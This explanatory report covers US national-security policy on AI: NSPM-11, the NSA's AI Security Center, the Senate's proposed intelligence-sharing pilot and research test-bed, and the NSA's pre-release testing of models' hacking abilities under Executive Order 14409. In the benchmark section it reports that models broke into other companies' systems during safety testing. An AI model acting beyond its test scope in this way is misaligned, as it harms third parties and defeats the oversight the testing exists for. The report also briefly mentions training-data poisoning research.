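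Most of NSPM-11 aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) attributes this to a growing view in the White House that the agencies were too slow to adopt it. Only one paragraph, Section 4(c), covers the protection of commercial AI. It orders the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director, acting through the AI Security Center, to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". Neither Section 6504 nor Section 6601 mentions distillation attacks.

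The agencies "shall" seek partnerships with "willing" companies, so the agencies must try, but a company can refuse without breaking any rule. The partnerships "may" include shared intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, joint security research, better protection for data centres, and technical support like that given to military suppliers. Because none of these is required, an agency could comply by offering one company a briefing and another a full programme.

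Military suppliers accept security duties in their contracts as a condition of government work, but an AI company could receive similar technical support under Section 4(c) without taking on similar duties.

In NSPM-11, Trump did not say how the agencies should choose among willing companies, and he made the whole memorandum subject to available funds. Under Section 7(c), the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a small developer that asked for help and got none could complain to Congress but could not sue under it.

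The division of labour also changed. Under NSM-25, the Commerce Department was the developers' main contact for testing. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, and the Commerce Secretary is not among them. Three days earlier, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order on judging models before release, had given the department a consulting role. Section 4(c) does not name the FBI, although the bureau leads counterintelligence inside the United States and its director is an addressee. The agencies have to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so a developer may hear from several of them separately.

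NSPM-11 omits some of Biden's protective measures. It does not instruct the foreign investment committee or order anyone to map weak points in the supply chain, though Section 6601 now covers part of that mapping by statute. Biden had also called the entry of highly skilled foreign AI workers a national security priority, but NSPM-11 mentions company workers only in connection with vetting them.

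### Collecting intelligence about foreign AI

Section 4(e) sets two tasks concerning foreign AI, neither with a deadline. The Director of National Intelligence "shall prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American national security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". The work ranges from chips and data to finished models, their uses, and foreign governments' AI policies. The Secretary of State must write a strategy for working with allies on these threats and sharing findings with them where appropriate.

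In 2024 Biden asked for intelligence priorities that would reveal threats to American AI, while Trump later asked for intelligence on foreign AI itself. The two requests overlap, because an agency that gathers intelligence from inside a foreign laboratory may learn what that laboratory has taken from an American one. But Trump's order also covers progress made without theft, if it threatens American competitiveness.

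Section 4(e) sets a priority for agencies that already have legal authority to spy abroad, and it gives them no new powers over American companies. The difficulty comes when the agencies share what they learn. President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence, Executive Order 14086, allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect national security, and not to give American companies a commercial advantage. NSPM-11 does not withdraw that order. A warning that a foreign service is trying to break into a developer's network is clearly permitted. A description of a Chinese rival's unpublished training method would be much harder to justify, even if it showed what the rival might try to steal next.

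### What the agencies delivered

NSPM-11 set two main deadlines, 90 and 120 days from 5 June 2026. By 3 September, the agencies had to produce a classified annex, a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, and a roadmap for secure computing facilities. The tasks due by 3 October included the partnerships under Section 4(c), standard methods for testing AI, and a joint strategy with "baseline AI security practices".

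The strategy covers less than its stated aim suggests. Trump wanted it to protect "America's most critical AI systems", many of which belong to private companies, but the baseline practices are for the "national security enterprise". NSPM-11 defines that as the Department of War, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role, so it does not include commercial developers.

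The agencies could have met most of these deadlines without the public noticing, so the lack of a public document is poor evidence that an agency was late. The annex is secret, White House officials review the strategy and testing methods before any publication, and the agencies don't have to announce a partnership.

The most relevant public product is the distillation advisory that NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September, between the two deadlines. It addresses the only form of attack that Section 4(c) names, and its markings allow anyone to share it, but it is not itself a partnership. It also only partly matches the guidance that Congress ordered in Section 6601, because Congress asked for advice on theft by states and the advisory concerns commercial firms. The agencies did not label it as that guidance.

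Another NSA document, on supply-chain risks, recommends checking the integrity of data and models and keeping a list of every component in an AI system, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. This advice is more relevant to sabotage through a supplier, which Section 6601 includes, than to what a thief would gain. The guidance on misbehaving AI agents that NSA (2026) announced on 20 October does not cover theft by foreign states.

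The NSA was also issuing AI guidance well before Congress required it. A Department of War list of NSA publications shows advice on securing AI since November 2023, including a paper on data security in May 2025. A new document on AI security is therefore not enough to show that the NSA is carrying out Section 6601. The statute lets the director keep the required guidance classified, so the NSA could also have finished it without announcing it.

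The best official evidence for the partnerships is the NSA's statement of 8 December, reported by Lotz, that it "is collaborating with the labs". The quoted passages include no company names or start date for the collaboration, so they cannot show whether the NSA met the October deadline.

### Duties on agencies and duties on companies

The table sorts the main provisions by what they require and of whom.

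| Provision | Agencies must | Agencies may | Companies must |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 (2024, withdrawn in 2026) | Review intelligence priorities, map weak points in the supply chain, build classified tests | Help companies where appropriate | Do nothing; testing was voluntary |
| Section 6504 (statute) | Establish the AI Security Center; explain any closure to Congress in advance | Give the centre further tasks | Do nothing |
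| Section 6601 (statute) | Write and publish guidance against theft by states | Work with companies and supply computing power | Do nothing; collaboration is voluntary |
| NSPM-11, Section 4(c) | Develop partnerships with willing companies | Choose what help each partnership includes | Do nothing; they can refuse |
| NSPM-11, Section 4(e) | Give priority to intelligence on foreign AI; write a strategy for working with allies | Decide which findings to share | Do nothing |

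A developer with poor security could therefore ignore the NSA's guidance, turn down a partnership and still comply with every provision listed. One argument for keeping cooperation voluntary is that a company that fears punishment may hide a break-in from the government. Another is that the NSA knows less than the developer about how a frontier model is built. But voluntary programmes attract companies that already take security seriously, and a foreign intelligence service can choose to attack one that does not.

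Contracts can turn some of this advice into obligations. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their technology on its classified networks. Another part of the 2026 defence act directs the Pentagon to set security requirements for the AI it buys, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects NSPM-11's policies to reach suppliers through contracts too, and its *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) highlights the order to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with those policies. Such terms bind only developers that sign contracts with the government, and they need not cover the systems on which those developers train their commercial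 models.

A future president could withdraw NSPM-11, which would cancel the order to seek partnerships and the priority for intelligence on foreign AI. The AI Security Center and the duty to write guidance would remain, and the NSA could choose to continue its partnerships, since Section 6601 permits voluntary collaboration. Congress can revise both statutes in any annual intelligence act, and the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* has already reached the Senate's calendar. Unless Congress amends Section 6504, an NSA director will be able to close the centre from the end of 2027.

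## What do the agencies do for an AI company?

Under NSPM-11, American agencies can partner with an AI company to warn it about foreign spies, brief its staff on secret intelligence, help it vet employees, test its defences, share research and advise it on protecting data centres. In its December 2026 statement, which Lotz quoted, the NSA did not specify which of these it provides. The most detailed public plan for such help is S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027, which has not become law.

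### The forms of help

An agency can send a company a threat warning when it learns that a foreign intelligence service is interested in the company. The agency removes any detail that could expose its source and tells the company's security team what to look for. The most useful warnings include something a computer can search for, such as the internet address an intruder connects from.

A classified briefing covers the wider threat, such as which foreign intelligence services want AI research and how they approach employees. Everyone attending needs a security clearance, which is the government's permission to see classified information, granted after a background check. They also need a work-related reason to know the particular secret. For the most sensitive material, they meet in a room built to keep out phones and listening devices. A security chief may learn which system to protect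 first but be unable to explain why to colleagues without clearance, such as those in the finance department.

Staff vetting begins with checks any employer can make of identity documents, degrees and former jobs. An agency could add information from its own files. Clearances follow a formal procedure in which the applicant fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check it, and officials decide under published standards. Rejected applicants can usually learn the reasons and appeal. NSPM-11 sets out no such procedure for ordinary commercial jobs. If an agency only hinted that a company should avoid someone, the company would have no reason to give the applicant, who would then have nothing to contest.

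In a joint security exercise, the company and the agency first agree in writing which systems the agency may attack, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime. The agency's specialists then pose as a foreign intelligence service. They might start with an ordinary employee's password and try to reach a file that stands in for the model's weights, while the company's defenders try to stop them. Afterwards, the two sides compare records to find the steps the defenders missed.

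The agency will probably hold back its best techniques, since it may need them against foreign targets. It may also discover a flaw in widely used software. American agencies use a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report such a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. Section 710 of S. 4615 would require the NSA director to evaluate how well that review identifies weaknesses in AI, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

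In shared research, agencies and companies pool people, data or computing power. They might, for example, develop hardware that can run a model without exposing its weights to the machine's operator. The agency knows how a skilled attacker would approach such a device, and the developer knows how fast it must be. A law firm's briefing on the legal analysis site Mondaq reports that the administration wants the partnerships to support research that companies "cannot undertake alone". Under the same memorandum, a planned "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" would let the government call on private AI specialists when needed. The law firm asks whether taking part might become an unwritten condition of government business.

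An agency could inspect a data centre, look for hidden devices, check the contractors who maintain the power and cooling, and advise on separating the most sensitive computers from the rest. Developers often rent their computing power, so the building's owner or the cloud provider would also have to agree.

### From an intercepted message to a security team

Agencies rarely publish their warnings, so the case below is invented, but its steps follow the usual American rules for handling intelligence.

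Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign intelligence officer mentions the stolen password of a contractor at an American AI developer. An analyst translates the message, judges whether it is genuine and writes a report. The report is top secret, because a reader could work out which channel the NSA is monitoring. The NSA also normally replaces the names of Americans and American companies with labels such as "a US company", so an official at another agency who wants to warn the developer may first have to ask the NSA which company it is. Section 602 of S. 4615 would put the procedures for answering such requests into law.

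The agencies then decide whether to warn the developer. A 2015 intelligence directive requires them to warn people who face murder, serious injury or kidnapping, but it does not cover the theft of trade secrets. The NSA might prefer to keep listening, because if the developer suddenly disables the contractor's account, the foreign officer may guess that the channel is monitored and switch to another.

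If the agencies choose to warn a company, someone must write a less secret version of the report. Intelligence reports often contain a "tear line", below which the author repeats the main point without the details that would reveal the source. The author names the contractor above the line, but may write below it only that intruders are using contractors' accounts at technology companies.

The FBI or the NSA then contacts the developer. If the security chief has the right clearance, an officer can show the chief the full report in a secure room. But the chief can't give the contractor's name to the engineers who manage the accounts unless they are cleared too. The chief could order every contractor to change passwords, which would shut out the intruder and help hide the source. The engineers still wouldn't know whose past activity to examine, so they might never find out what the intruder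 had already copied. A developer with no cleared staff would get only the vague version and might treat it as a routine alert.

The developer therefore receives information later and in less detail because of secrecy. Agencies can reduce the delay by deciding in advance what they may release and by giving security clearances to a few people at each company before an emergency.

### Clearances and foreign staff

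A government agency, or a contractor that already does classified work, must sponsor a person's application for a clearance and show that the job requires access. The Senate committee wants faster clearance decisions for leading AI companies and researchers, or "one-time read-ins", which let a person see a particular secret without full, lasting access. It believes either would "dramatically enhance" the country's ability to identify and counter foreign threats.

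How long a clearance takes is hard to establish. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that clearances for new staff have become faster, but, like Congress's auditors, it is concerned that the government's figures on timing may be unreliable. The committee is also wary of shortcuts, and asked the Director of National Intelligence for an annual count of interim clearances and other approvals that depart from the normal standards. That count could include fast-tracked AI staff.

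Faster processing would not help most foreign employees, because the United States generally gives clearances only to its own citizens. A foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, but not to top secret material or intelligence. Many researchers at American AI companies come from abroad, including China. The engineer who best understands a training system may therefore be barred from a briefing about how a foreign intelligence service plans to attack it.

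A company can't solve this by hiring only Americans. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. It also forbids discrimination by national origin. A developer that turned away Chinese researchers would also lose talent to its rivals, possibly including rivals in China. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence is considering a stricter approach for the government's own laboratories. The committee says its bill would withhold intelligence funding from the national laboratories unless they refuse entry to people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

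Nationality is a crude measure of risk. A foreign service can bribe an American citizen, and a Chinese researcher may have moved to the United States to get away from the Chinese government. Relatives in an authoritarian country make an employee easier to threaten, but that employee is the victim of the threat. Staff are less likely to report an approach from a foreign service if they expect to lose their jobs for reporting it. Checks before hiring also miss people whom a foreign service recruits later, so companies need to limit what each employee can access and watch for unusual copying.

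### Companies hire their own intelligence officers

Developers are building some of this expertise themselves. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that drew partly on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has reportedly recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Meta bars other employees from the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

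In August 2025 OpenAI also appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, who founded the AI Security Center when he ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they join.

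Former intelligence officers know how spies recruit people and which official to call when something looks wrong. Some can regain a clearance faster than a newcomer could get one. They also give large developers an advantage, since a start-up is unlikely to have a former NSA director on its board. If agencies share information more readily with people they know, the smallest companies may get the least help.

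Section 605 of S. 4615 would also move people in the other direction, by creating a fellowship for intelligence employees to work at technology companies and then return to their agencies. A fellow who had seen how a developer trains and stores its models could write warnings that its engineers can use, but the developer would have to trust the fellow with its methods.

### How the help for defence contractors differs

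The government has protected defence contractors' secrets for decades, and contractors take on obligations in return. A company that needs to hold classified documents must obtain a clearance for the business as well as for individual employees. Officials examine whether foreigners own or control the company, inspect its premises and require it to report suspicious contacts. The NSA offers free services to companies that have military contracts or hold non-public military information. These include blocking connections to known malicious internet addresses and scanning for exposed systems.

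| | Defence contractor with classified work | AI company in a voluntary partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for help | Contracts and federal security rules | Agreement between the company and the agency |
| Clearances | The government sponsors the company and the staff who need access | Depends on whether an agency or another contract provides a reason |
| Security standards | Compulsory for classified and other sensitive military information | None under NSPM-11 |
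| Reporting a break-in | Compulsory within 72 hours if it affects certain military information | Voluntary under NSPM-11 |
| Foreign ownership | Officials may require changes or refuse clearance | NSPM-11 sets no test |

Many leading developers also have military contracts, so one company can belong to both categories, but the strict rules apply only to its military work.

The difference comes partly from who owns the secret. A contractor usually designs a missile for the government, which can classify the design. An AI developer pays for its own commercial model, and the government generally cannot classify information that it does not own or control and did not order. Copying the contractors' system would therefore require a new law or the developers' consent. If a frontier developer restricted its main model to cleared citizens, as a missile factory can do with a design, it would also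 exclude many of the people who build the model.

### The Senate's plan for sharing intelligence

Section 701 of S. 4615, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the NSA director 180 days from enactment to set up a pilot programme to share intelligence with AI companies. The director would run it for three years through the AI Security Center. If Congress enacted the section at the end of 2026, the pilot could run until mid-2030. The centre's existing legal protection from closure ends in December 2027, so the pilot would give the NSA a reason to keep the centre open after that.

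The senators define "threat information" as information on five subjects:

- foreign adversaries' use of American companies' products or research for propaganda, hacking, weapons design or surveillance that threatens Americans;
- threats from those countries, including technical signs that an intruder has compromised an AI system or its supply chain;
- secret or fraudulent access to a company's systems to take technology, including by extracting a model's capabilities;
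- sabotage of an AI system, its training data or its supply chain;
- concerns that companies or researchers themselves raise about such activity.

The definition clearly covers distillation and sabotage. It does not mention hidden recorders or attempts to recruit employees, although its general reference to threats from foreign adversaries could include them. The first subject concerns the harm that foreign states do with American AI, so it extends the pilot beyond protecting companies. A developer could use information about this harm to find and close the accounts of foreign hackers.

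The NSA could share intelligence with one company or several at once. It would have to write procedures for removing sensitive details from intelligence or lowering its classification, so that companies could use it. The senators suggest methods such as tear lines, classified annexes and cleared company staff. These would address the weakest part of the invented case above, where the useful details stayed above the tear line. But Section 701 sets no deadline for delivering a warning, and the director "may" authorise sharing but does not have to share any particular report.

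Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity. A developer that learned about a Chinese rival's research could not use that knowledge to plan a product, which reduces the risk that the NSA would become a source of commercial intelligence. Participants could share the material only with other covered persons and the intelligence community, unless the director gave permission. CISA and CAISI, the civilian agencies that handle cyber defence and AI testing, belong to neither group, so a developer would need permission to discuss a warning with them. CISA already had only a marginal role in the government's AI work. It has no visible role in a White House AI security task force, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

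Section 701 also protects information that companies share with the government. Officials would have to withhold this information from freedom of information requests, and a company would not lose trade-secret protection or legal privilege by sharing it. These safeguards matter to a developer that wants to report a break-in without showing rivals how its systems work.

Other legal risks would remain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from certain lawsuits over sharing cyber threat data, relaxed competition law for that purpose and limited regulators' use of the data. Section 701 contains none of these protections. Customers or shareholders could still sue a developer that reported its own security failure. Two rivals comparing suspicious accounts, as the September distillation advisory recommends, would have to rely on other laws for protection.

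### Who could join the pilot?

To take part, a company or individual must be a "covered person". Under the senators' conditions, a covered person must be a US citizen, must develop, deploy or operate AI models or "critical enabling infrastructure", and must provide those services to the intelligence community or the Defense Department.

The citizenship condition is oddly worded, since people do not normally call a company a citizen. The senators evidently had companies in mind, because they refer elsewhere in the section to the employees of a covered person. The NSA would still have to decide how to treat an American developer with large foreign shareholders. An individual researcher who is a permanent resident but not a citizen would not qualify.

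The third condition excludes more of the industry. The large developers that supply the Department of War could probably join, but a start-up with a valuable training method and no military customers could not. Neither could a university laboratory or a company that sells only to civilian departments. A data-centre owner whose only customer is a developer might also be excluded, even if that developer took part. Foreign intelligence services choose targets for what they hold, and a small supplier may be the easiest way into a large developer.

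A separate requirement to have a military or intelligence customer adds little to the criteria in Section 701, which lets the director consider a company's security, its cleared staff and its willingness to clear more. Government suppliers are more likely to have cleared staff and secure rooms, a theft from them could also harm military operations, and a small pilot carries less risk of leaks. These are reasons to start with companies that can protect secrets, and the director could already select for that without the requirement.

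It could also give the government leverage. The director may not exclude a covered person for political or ideological views, or choose participants in a way that gives one an advantage over another. But a company would stop being a covered person, whatever its views, if it lost its only defence contract, for example under NSPM-11's rule on repeated conflicts with administration policy. It could then lose access to warnings even though foreign interest in its models had not changed.

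Section 701 protects information from a wider range of organisations than can receive intelligence through its pilot. The protection from disclosure covers information from any "other entity or individual", so a university could report an attack in confidence, but it could not receive intelligence through the pilot. The committee's summary describes the pilot as serving "frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers", but the definition does not refer to how advanced a company's models are.

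### The gap in counterintelligence

The Senate committee said it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in how the government engages leading AI firms and researchers on counterintelligence risks. It did not say who told it this or how many companies had gone without help. The finding is still significant because the committee can question agencies about classified work, and it approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026.

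To close the gap, the committee directed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division to produce a joint strategy. They are to offer AI vendors threat intelligence and defensive briefings, and to exchange information with them. The strategy would also cover infrastructure providers and academic or non-profit researchers, even those without government customers, so it could reach many of those Section 701 leaves out.

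The FBI is well suited to this work because it has offices across the country and can investigate an attempt to recruit an employee. But the committee put the direction in the report that accompanies the bill, and that report is not law. Agencies usually follow such directions because the committee oversees them and influences their budgets. The committee set no deadline for the strategy and announced no separate funding for it.

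In NSPM-11, the White House had already directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to Defense One's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The law firm's briefing on Mondaq connects similar wording to the government's wish for quick access to the latest models. An FBI officer might therefore warn a developer about spies while other officials are asking it for access to a new product.

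S. 4615 would also make it easier to convict people of economic espionage after a theft. In these cases, Section 810 would treat any enterprise based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as an instrument of a foreign government, which would weaken the distinction between spying for a state and stealing for a business. Under that definition, proof that the former Google engineer Linwei Ding meant to benefit his own company in China might have saved the espionage convictions that the judge threw out.

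### A test-bed for outside researchers

Section 704 would also require the AI Security Center to give company and university researchers subsidised access to a research test-bed, a secure computing environment for experiments. With the developer's consent, researchers could use it to study a commercial model before release. Other federal agencies could pay to use the test-bed.

A university team might try to extract a model's hidden reasoning or plant a harmful instruction in its training data. Such a team now usually depends on whatever access a developer chooses to give. In the test-bed, the developer could allow closer study without handing over its files. The NSA could restrict publication only as far as necessary to protect classified information or the developer's confidential information. This limit would protect researchers fairly well, though the NSA would interpret it.

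The senators would encourage developers to take part by requiring the NSA to give them security guidance based on the tests. Developers would not have to follow the guidance, but they could use it to protect a model or make the model less useful to foreign hackers and weapons designers.

Senators proposed a similar test-bed in 2024, and parts of the new text look out of date. The director would have to use, as far as practicable, resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some of those resources may still exist, but Section 704 sets aside no public sum to replace any that are gone.

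### Has either bill become law?

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill, H.R. 9624, in a closed session in the summer of 2026. According to the committee's summary, the bill would "codify and expand" the role of the AI Security Center and strengthen requirements for sharing information on AI threats. It is unclear why the centre's role needs codifying, because Congress already gave the centre a basis in law in 2024. The summary does not list an information-sharing pilot for AI companies or a research test-bed.

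The House bill includes a pilot for sharing intelligence on cyber threats, but it is for state and local governments, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*. The bill's main AI provisions concern the agencies' own use of AI. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) highlights a plan for a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community.

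Neither bill had become law by 8 December 2026. On that day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes an intelligence authorisation act as one of its nine divisions. Both chambers must pass the negotiated bill and the president must sign it before it takes effect. Negotiators can rewrite or drop a committee's proposals, as they did with the test-bed in 2024. Sections 701 and 704 of S. 4615 therefore show what the Senate committee wanted, but the final act may differ.

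## How does the NSA judge a model before release?

The NSA tests how well an unreleased AI model can break into computer systems, and its director decides whether the model crosses a secret threshold. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model", and its developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before any outside organisation gets it. President Trump set up this process in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. Companies choose whether to take part. The government has not published the tests, the threshold or the terms for companies, so outsiders have to rely on the order and on press reports.

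### Why a spy agency became an evaluator

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public because it was unusually good at hacking. Mythos could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Exploiting a flaw means using it to enter or control a system, which is usually harder than finding the flaw. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software first.

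These organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, credited Mythos with helping it deal with more than 400 security bugs in April. A hostile state with the same model could have found many of the same flaws and kept them for its own use. The government therefore had a reason to examine such models early, while it could still repair its own systems.

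People familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026) that the NSA was testing Mythos by May. The agency has experience attacking and defending computer systems, and its staff have the clearances to run a model against classified networks.

Officials disagreed about who should lead testing. The White House considered having the Pentagon run safety tests on AI sold to federal, state and local governments (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was signing agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Commerce officials resisted a proposal to put an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. One person called the dispute a "knife fight" in Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's Washington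 Post story, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. Trump's order settled much of the dispute in the NSA's favour.

### What did Mythos do to classified systems?

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, nine days after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner claimed that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

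Later that month, an unnamed US official gave a milder account in the Associated Press story *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested government systems together through Project Glasswing. Mythos had found certain flaws within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

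Some social media users turned Warner's remark into a claim that AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the agency was reportedly using Mythos to probe its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out those caveats.

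The official's account is more cautious but anonymous, and no published test report supports either version. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing when he made the remark, so he had a reason to choose the most striking version. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists later told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the same Associated Press story. The partners' results are stronger evidence of the model's ability because several companies openly reported them for their own software.

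### What the executive order sets up

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which is part of NIST.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. In a typical hacking test, the model gets a copy of a network with known weaknesses and a goal, such as reading a protected file. The testers record how far it gets and how much help it needs. The NSA has not disclosed whether its benchmark works this way. One risk of such tests is that a capable model may attack something outside the test. By early August, three developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping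 its AI rulebook private*, Fortune).

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a chemical weapon.

The sentence that gives the NSA director authority is ambiguous. It leaves "such a determination" to the director, but the passage before it covers setting the threshold, designating models and sharing assessments. In a letter published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. It makes more sense as a power to decide which models are covered, because the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. That would be a lot of consultation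 for a decision about sharing test results.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government early access, under conditions that protect the company's secrets and limit how officials use the model. The conditions must also address insider risk, since a government employee could steal the model. The order does not specify whether officials would use the model on the company's computers or receive a copy of its weights. A copy would give foreign spies a second place to steal the weights from.

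The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that use a covered model before its general release, mainly to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Without it, several organisations could use the same model to find the same flaw without any of them telling the software's maker.

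Section 3 ends with a clause that forbids reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer therefore does not need the NSA's approval to publish a model. But the clause covers only Section 3 and does not change the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls.

### Thirty days before what?

The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". This wording implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model. News reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release, but the public may not get the model until weeks or months after the other partners do.

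The White House may have contributed to the confusion. Its summary of the order offers the government and trusted partners up to 30 days' access before public release, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The unpublished framework could follow either version, but the order is the only legal text that outsiders can read.

The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one week would still comply with the order, although the NSA might not finish its tests in that time.

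An earlier draft, from May, reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). That would have given the agencies more time to test a model and fix the problems they found. It would also have put developers at a disadvantage, since they now release new models every few months and a model three months old may already be behind a competitor's. If the partners had to wait the full 90 days to receive the model, repairs to their own systems would have been delayed too.

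### One model's path through the process

The government has not published an example of a completed review. The one below is invented and follows the order's text.

Suppose an American developer finishes training a model called Heron in early January 2027 and plans to give it to trusted partners on 31 March. On 11 January the developer asks the government whether Heron is covered, and the NSA runs its benchmark. On 8 February the director, after consulting the other officials, decides that Heron crosses the threshold. The company learns the result but may never see the test questions, because the NSA shares its assessments only "as appropriate".

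The 30 days begin on 1 March. NSA specialists test Heron on copies of government networks, and on 10 March it finds a serious flaw in a common email program. The government reports the flaw through the clearinghouse, and the program's maker starts working on a fix. Meanwhile, the developer and officials agree on the partners, including a bank and an electricity company.

The partners receive Heron on 31 March and spend six weeks repairing their systems. The developer releases it to the public on 12 May, 72 days after the government first got access. If the 30 days had run before public release instead, the government would have got access on 12 April. The bank would then have been using Heron for 12 days before the NSA could begin.

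If the NSA decided on 25 March that Heron was too dangerous, officials could ask the developer to wait or to add safeguards, but Section 3 would not give them the power to require either. The developer could also have declined to take part in January, and the NSA would then have had to test Heron after its release or not at all. The developer would not break the order by refusing the request or by declining to take part.

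The order also provides no appeal. If the developer thought the NSA had overestimated Heron's abilities, it could argue its case to officials but could not sue under the order. It might struggle to argue well without seeing the tasks the NSA had used to judge Heron.

### What happened after the August deadline?

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials discussed the framework with more than a dozen companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

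It is unclear whether the document was final. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the companies had come to review "the current draft" and had raised the idea of another event. The White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies may have joined since then without saying so. The public evidence shows that the largest developers helped shape the framework, but not that they signed it.

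Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework may not cover them all. Two people at the August meeting told reporters, according to Gao, that the government would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A 30-day head start matters even more for these models, because the developer cannot withdraw them after release.

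The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House shares its details only with companies taking part in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An official had already defended limiting access to the details by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

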